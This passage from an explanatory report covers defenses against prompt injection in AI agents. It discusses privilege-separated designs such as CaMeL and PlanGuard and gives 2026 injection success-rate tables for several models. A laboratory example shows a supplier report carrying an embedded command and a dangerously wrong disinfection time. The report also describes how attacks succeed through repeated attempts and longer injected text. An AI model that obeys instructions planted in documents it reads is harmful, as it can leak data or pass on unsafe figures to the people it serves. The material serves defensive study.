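Another approach is to assume that a model reading untrusted text may follow instructions in it, and to limit the harm if it does. The best-known design is CaMeL, from 2025. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as using a privileged model that handles only trusted instructions and a quarantined model that handles untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the privileged model's plan and enforces rules about what each piece of data may be used for. The two-model idea comes from an earlier, less formal proposal called the Dual LLM pattern.

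With a design like this, the scientist's request would go differently:

1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program that searches for the disinfectant, gets a time in minutes, puts the number in the schedule and emails the schedule to the staff list.
2. The quarantined model reads the supplier's report and has to return a number. It has no tools, so it can't send anything even if it tries to obey the embedded command.
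3. The interpreter labels the number as coming from the supplier's report. Before each action, it checks such labels against the developer's rules, one of which might be that email addresses must come from the scientist or the laboratory's own directory.
4. The schedule goes to the staff. The stock list stays closed, because no step in the program opens it.

The schedule still gives the time as one minute. The developer can use the label to catch this by requiring the scientist's approval for any safety figure from outside the laboratory. Without such a rule, the design protects the laboratory's data but leaves the people cleaning its cabinets at risk.

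*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested designs that split the work between agents, using 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running on gpt-5-mini. When the only defense was requiring messages to follow a fixed format with named fields, which removes persuasive wording, 14.18 percent of the attacks still worked. When the only defense was keeping the agent that read the text away from the tools for acting, two attacks (0.31 percent) worked. With both defenses, none worked.

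These attack rates don't show how many legitimate tasks the separated agents could still complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a replication study's warning that testers should also report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the agent could take the necessary action. Removing an agent's email access, for example, prevents leaks by email but also stops the agent from sending legitimate messages. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that separating privileges can make an agent significantly less useful, and so isn't practical for every task.

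*PlanGuard* (2026) aims to preserve more of the agent's ability to respond to what it reads. One part of the system makes a plan from the user's request alone, and the software compares each action the agent proposes with that plan. If an action departs from the plan, a further check judges whether the change is a reasonable adaptation or the result of an injection. This check reintroduces a judgment that an attacker can try to influence.

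CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. Even a perfect version of CaMeL would leak whatever the task reveals. If the scientist tells the assistant to email the supplier when stocks run low, the supplier learns something about her stocks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore defines an agent as secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing beyond what a reference agent would already have leaked.

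### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now publish figures for how often injections work. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers coding, computer use, and web browsing. In the coding and computer-use tests, automated attackers had been trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. For web browsing, testers reused attacks developed against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario. The safeguards include probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browsing test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

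| Setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards (%) | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26 | 31 of 40 | 2.05 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 | 38 of 40 | 12.80 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07 | 2 of 14 | 0.07 | 2 of 14 |
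| Web browsing | 2.64 | 10 of 110 | 0 | 0 of 110 |

The coding figures are so much higher partly because Fable 5.1 often wasn't the model under attack. In the stronger coding test, a classifier that screens for hacking passed about 64 percent of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. A developer who passes hazardous requests to an older model needs to test that model against injection as well.

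An outside company, Gray Swan, compared models from several developers using attacks from public competitions. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest success rate against another developer's model was 9.2 percent, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The Claude models ran without their special safeguards against prompt injection, while the others may have had some.

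OpenAI reports that resistance to injections in third-party content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra. That average is per query, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0021 and 200 attempts, this gives about 34 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, though. The same formula applied to the 9.26 percent in Anthropic's earlier coding test predicts a success in every scenario, but the attacker failed completely in nine of the 40. Some tasks are evidently much more exposed than others, so a few can fail often even when the average is low.

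Models have become better at resisting attacks over the year. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14 percent, though the attackers may have differed. Willison quotes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which all 720 attempts failed against three July versions of Claude with full safeguards on.

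A score of zero still depends on how strong the attacker is. Opus 4.6 also scored zero in a coding test in February, when all 200 attacks failed. Seven months later, a stronger attacker succeeded against a newer model, Claude Opus 5, in all 40 coding scenarios.

### When the plan depends on the documents

Separation worked for the cleaning schedule because the privileged model could write every step without reading the report. But the scientist might instead ask her assistant to read 30 reports on failed vaccine candidates, work out why they failed, and order materials for the next experiment. No model can plan all of this from the request alone, because what to read next depends on what the assistant has just read, and which materials to order depends on its conclusions.

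*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* derives from first principles a limit on how safely a model can read untrusted documents. A model can't act on data unless that data influences its later output. A rule against obeying instructions in documents would stop many injections, but a document can also steer the model with misleading evidence, and a long one may shift its conclusions through framing alone.

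The developer can still limit how much influence the reports have. If the quarantined model must choose one of eight listed materials, the reports can pass on at most three bits, since log₂ 8 = 3. At worst, they cause the wrong choice from a list the laboratory has already approved. A 200-word summary is more useful, but it is long enough to contain new instructions. *Twin Agent* falls between these two options, compressing what passes from one agent to the other. Attacks on the strongest models seem to require fairly long injected text, so the compressed message may be too short to carry one. That protection would weaken if someone found shorter attacks.

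For work that requires close reading, it may be better to give one capable model all the reports and restrict what it can do afterward. It could write an analysis for the scientist, with sources, but have no access to the stock list or the ordering system. She would place the order herself, which takes her some time, and she could still believe a misleading report's claims when she reads them in the model's analysis.

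### Knowing enough to doubt a source

None of these designs checks whether the one-minute figure is plausible. A model might flag it as too low if its weights hold enough ordinary microbiology. Slocum's models often abandoned a false claim in their context when challenged, but they had learned the correct version in training.

A filtered assistant hasn't learned the correct version of a restricted protocol, so it would depend most on the store in the subjects where an error could do the most harm. The filtering experiments measured whether models could answer questions from an accurate passage, but didn't test whether they could spot errors in one.

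Part of judging a source is a general skill that stays in the weights. A model doesn't need to know the right answer to notice that the supplier is selling the product, that the report describes no experiment, or that an independent laboratory found something different. But agreement between documents is weaker evidence if one person could have planted all of them.

The model also has to learn this skill from training examples. Li's models became better at identifying toxic language when they trained on more of it, and OpenAI's model learned to resist injections by training against them. A developer who kept every dishonest or manipulative document out of training might make the assistant easier to fool. It seems safer to train the model on such documents, with labels that identify the deception, than to let it first encounter them in a search result.

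Those examples won't teach the model the correct temperature for a restricted protocol, so the store's administrator would have to check each protocol against the original before adding it and limit who can change it afterward.
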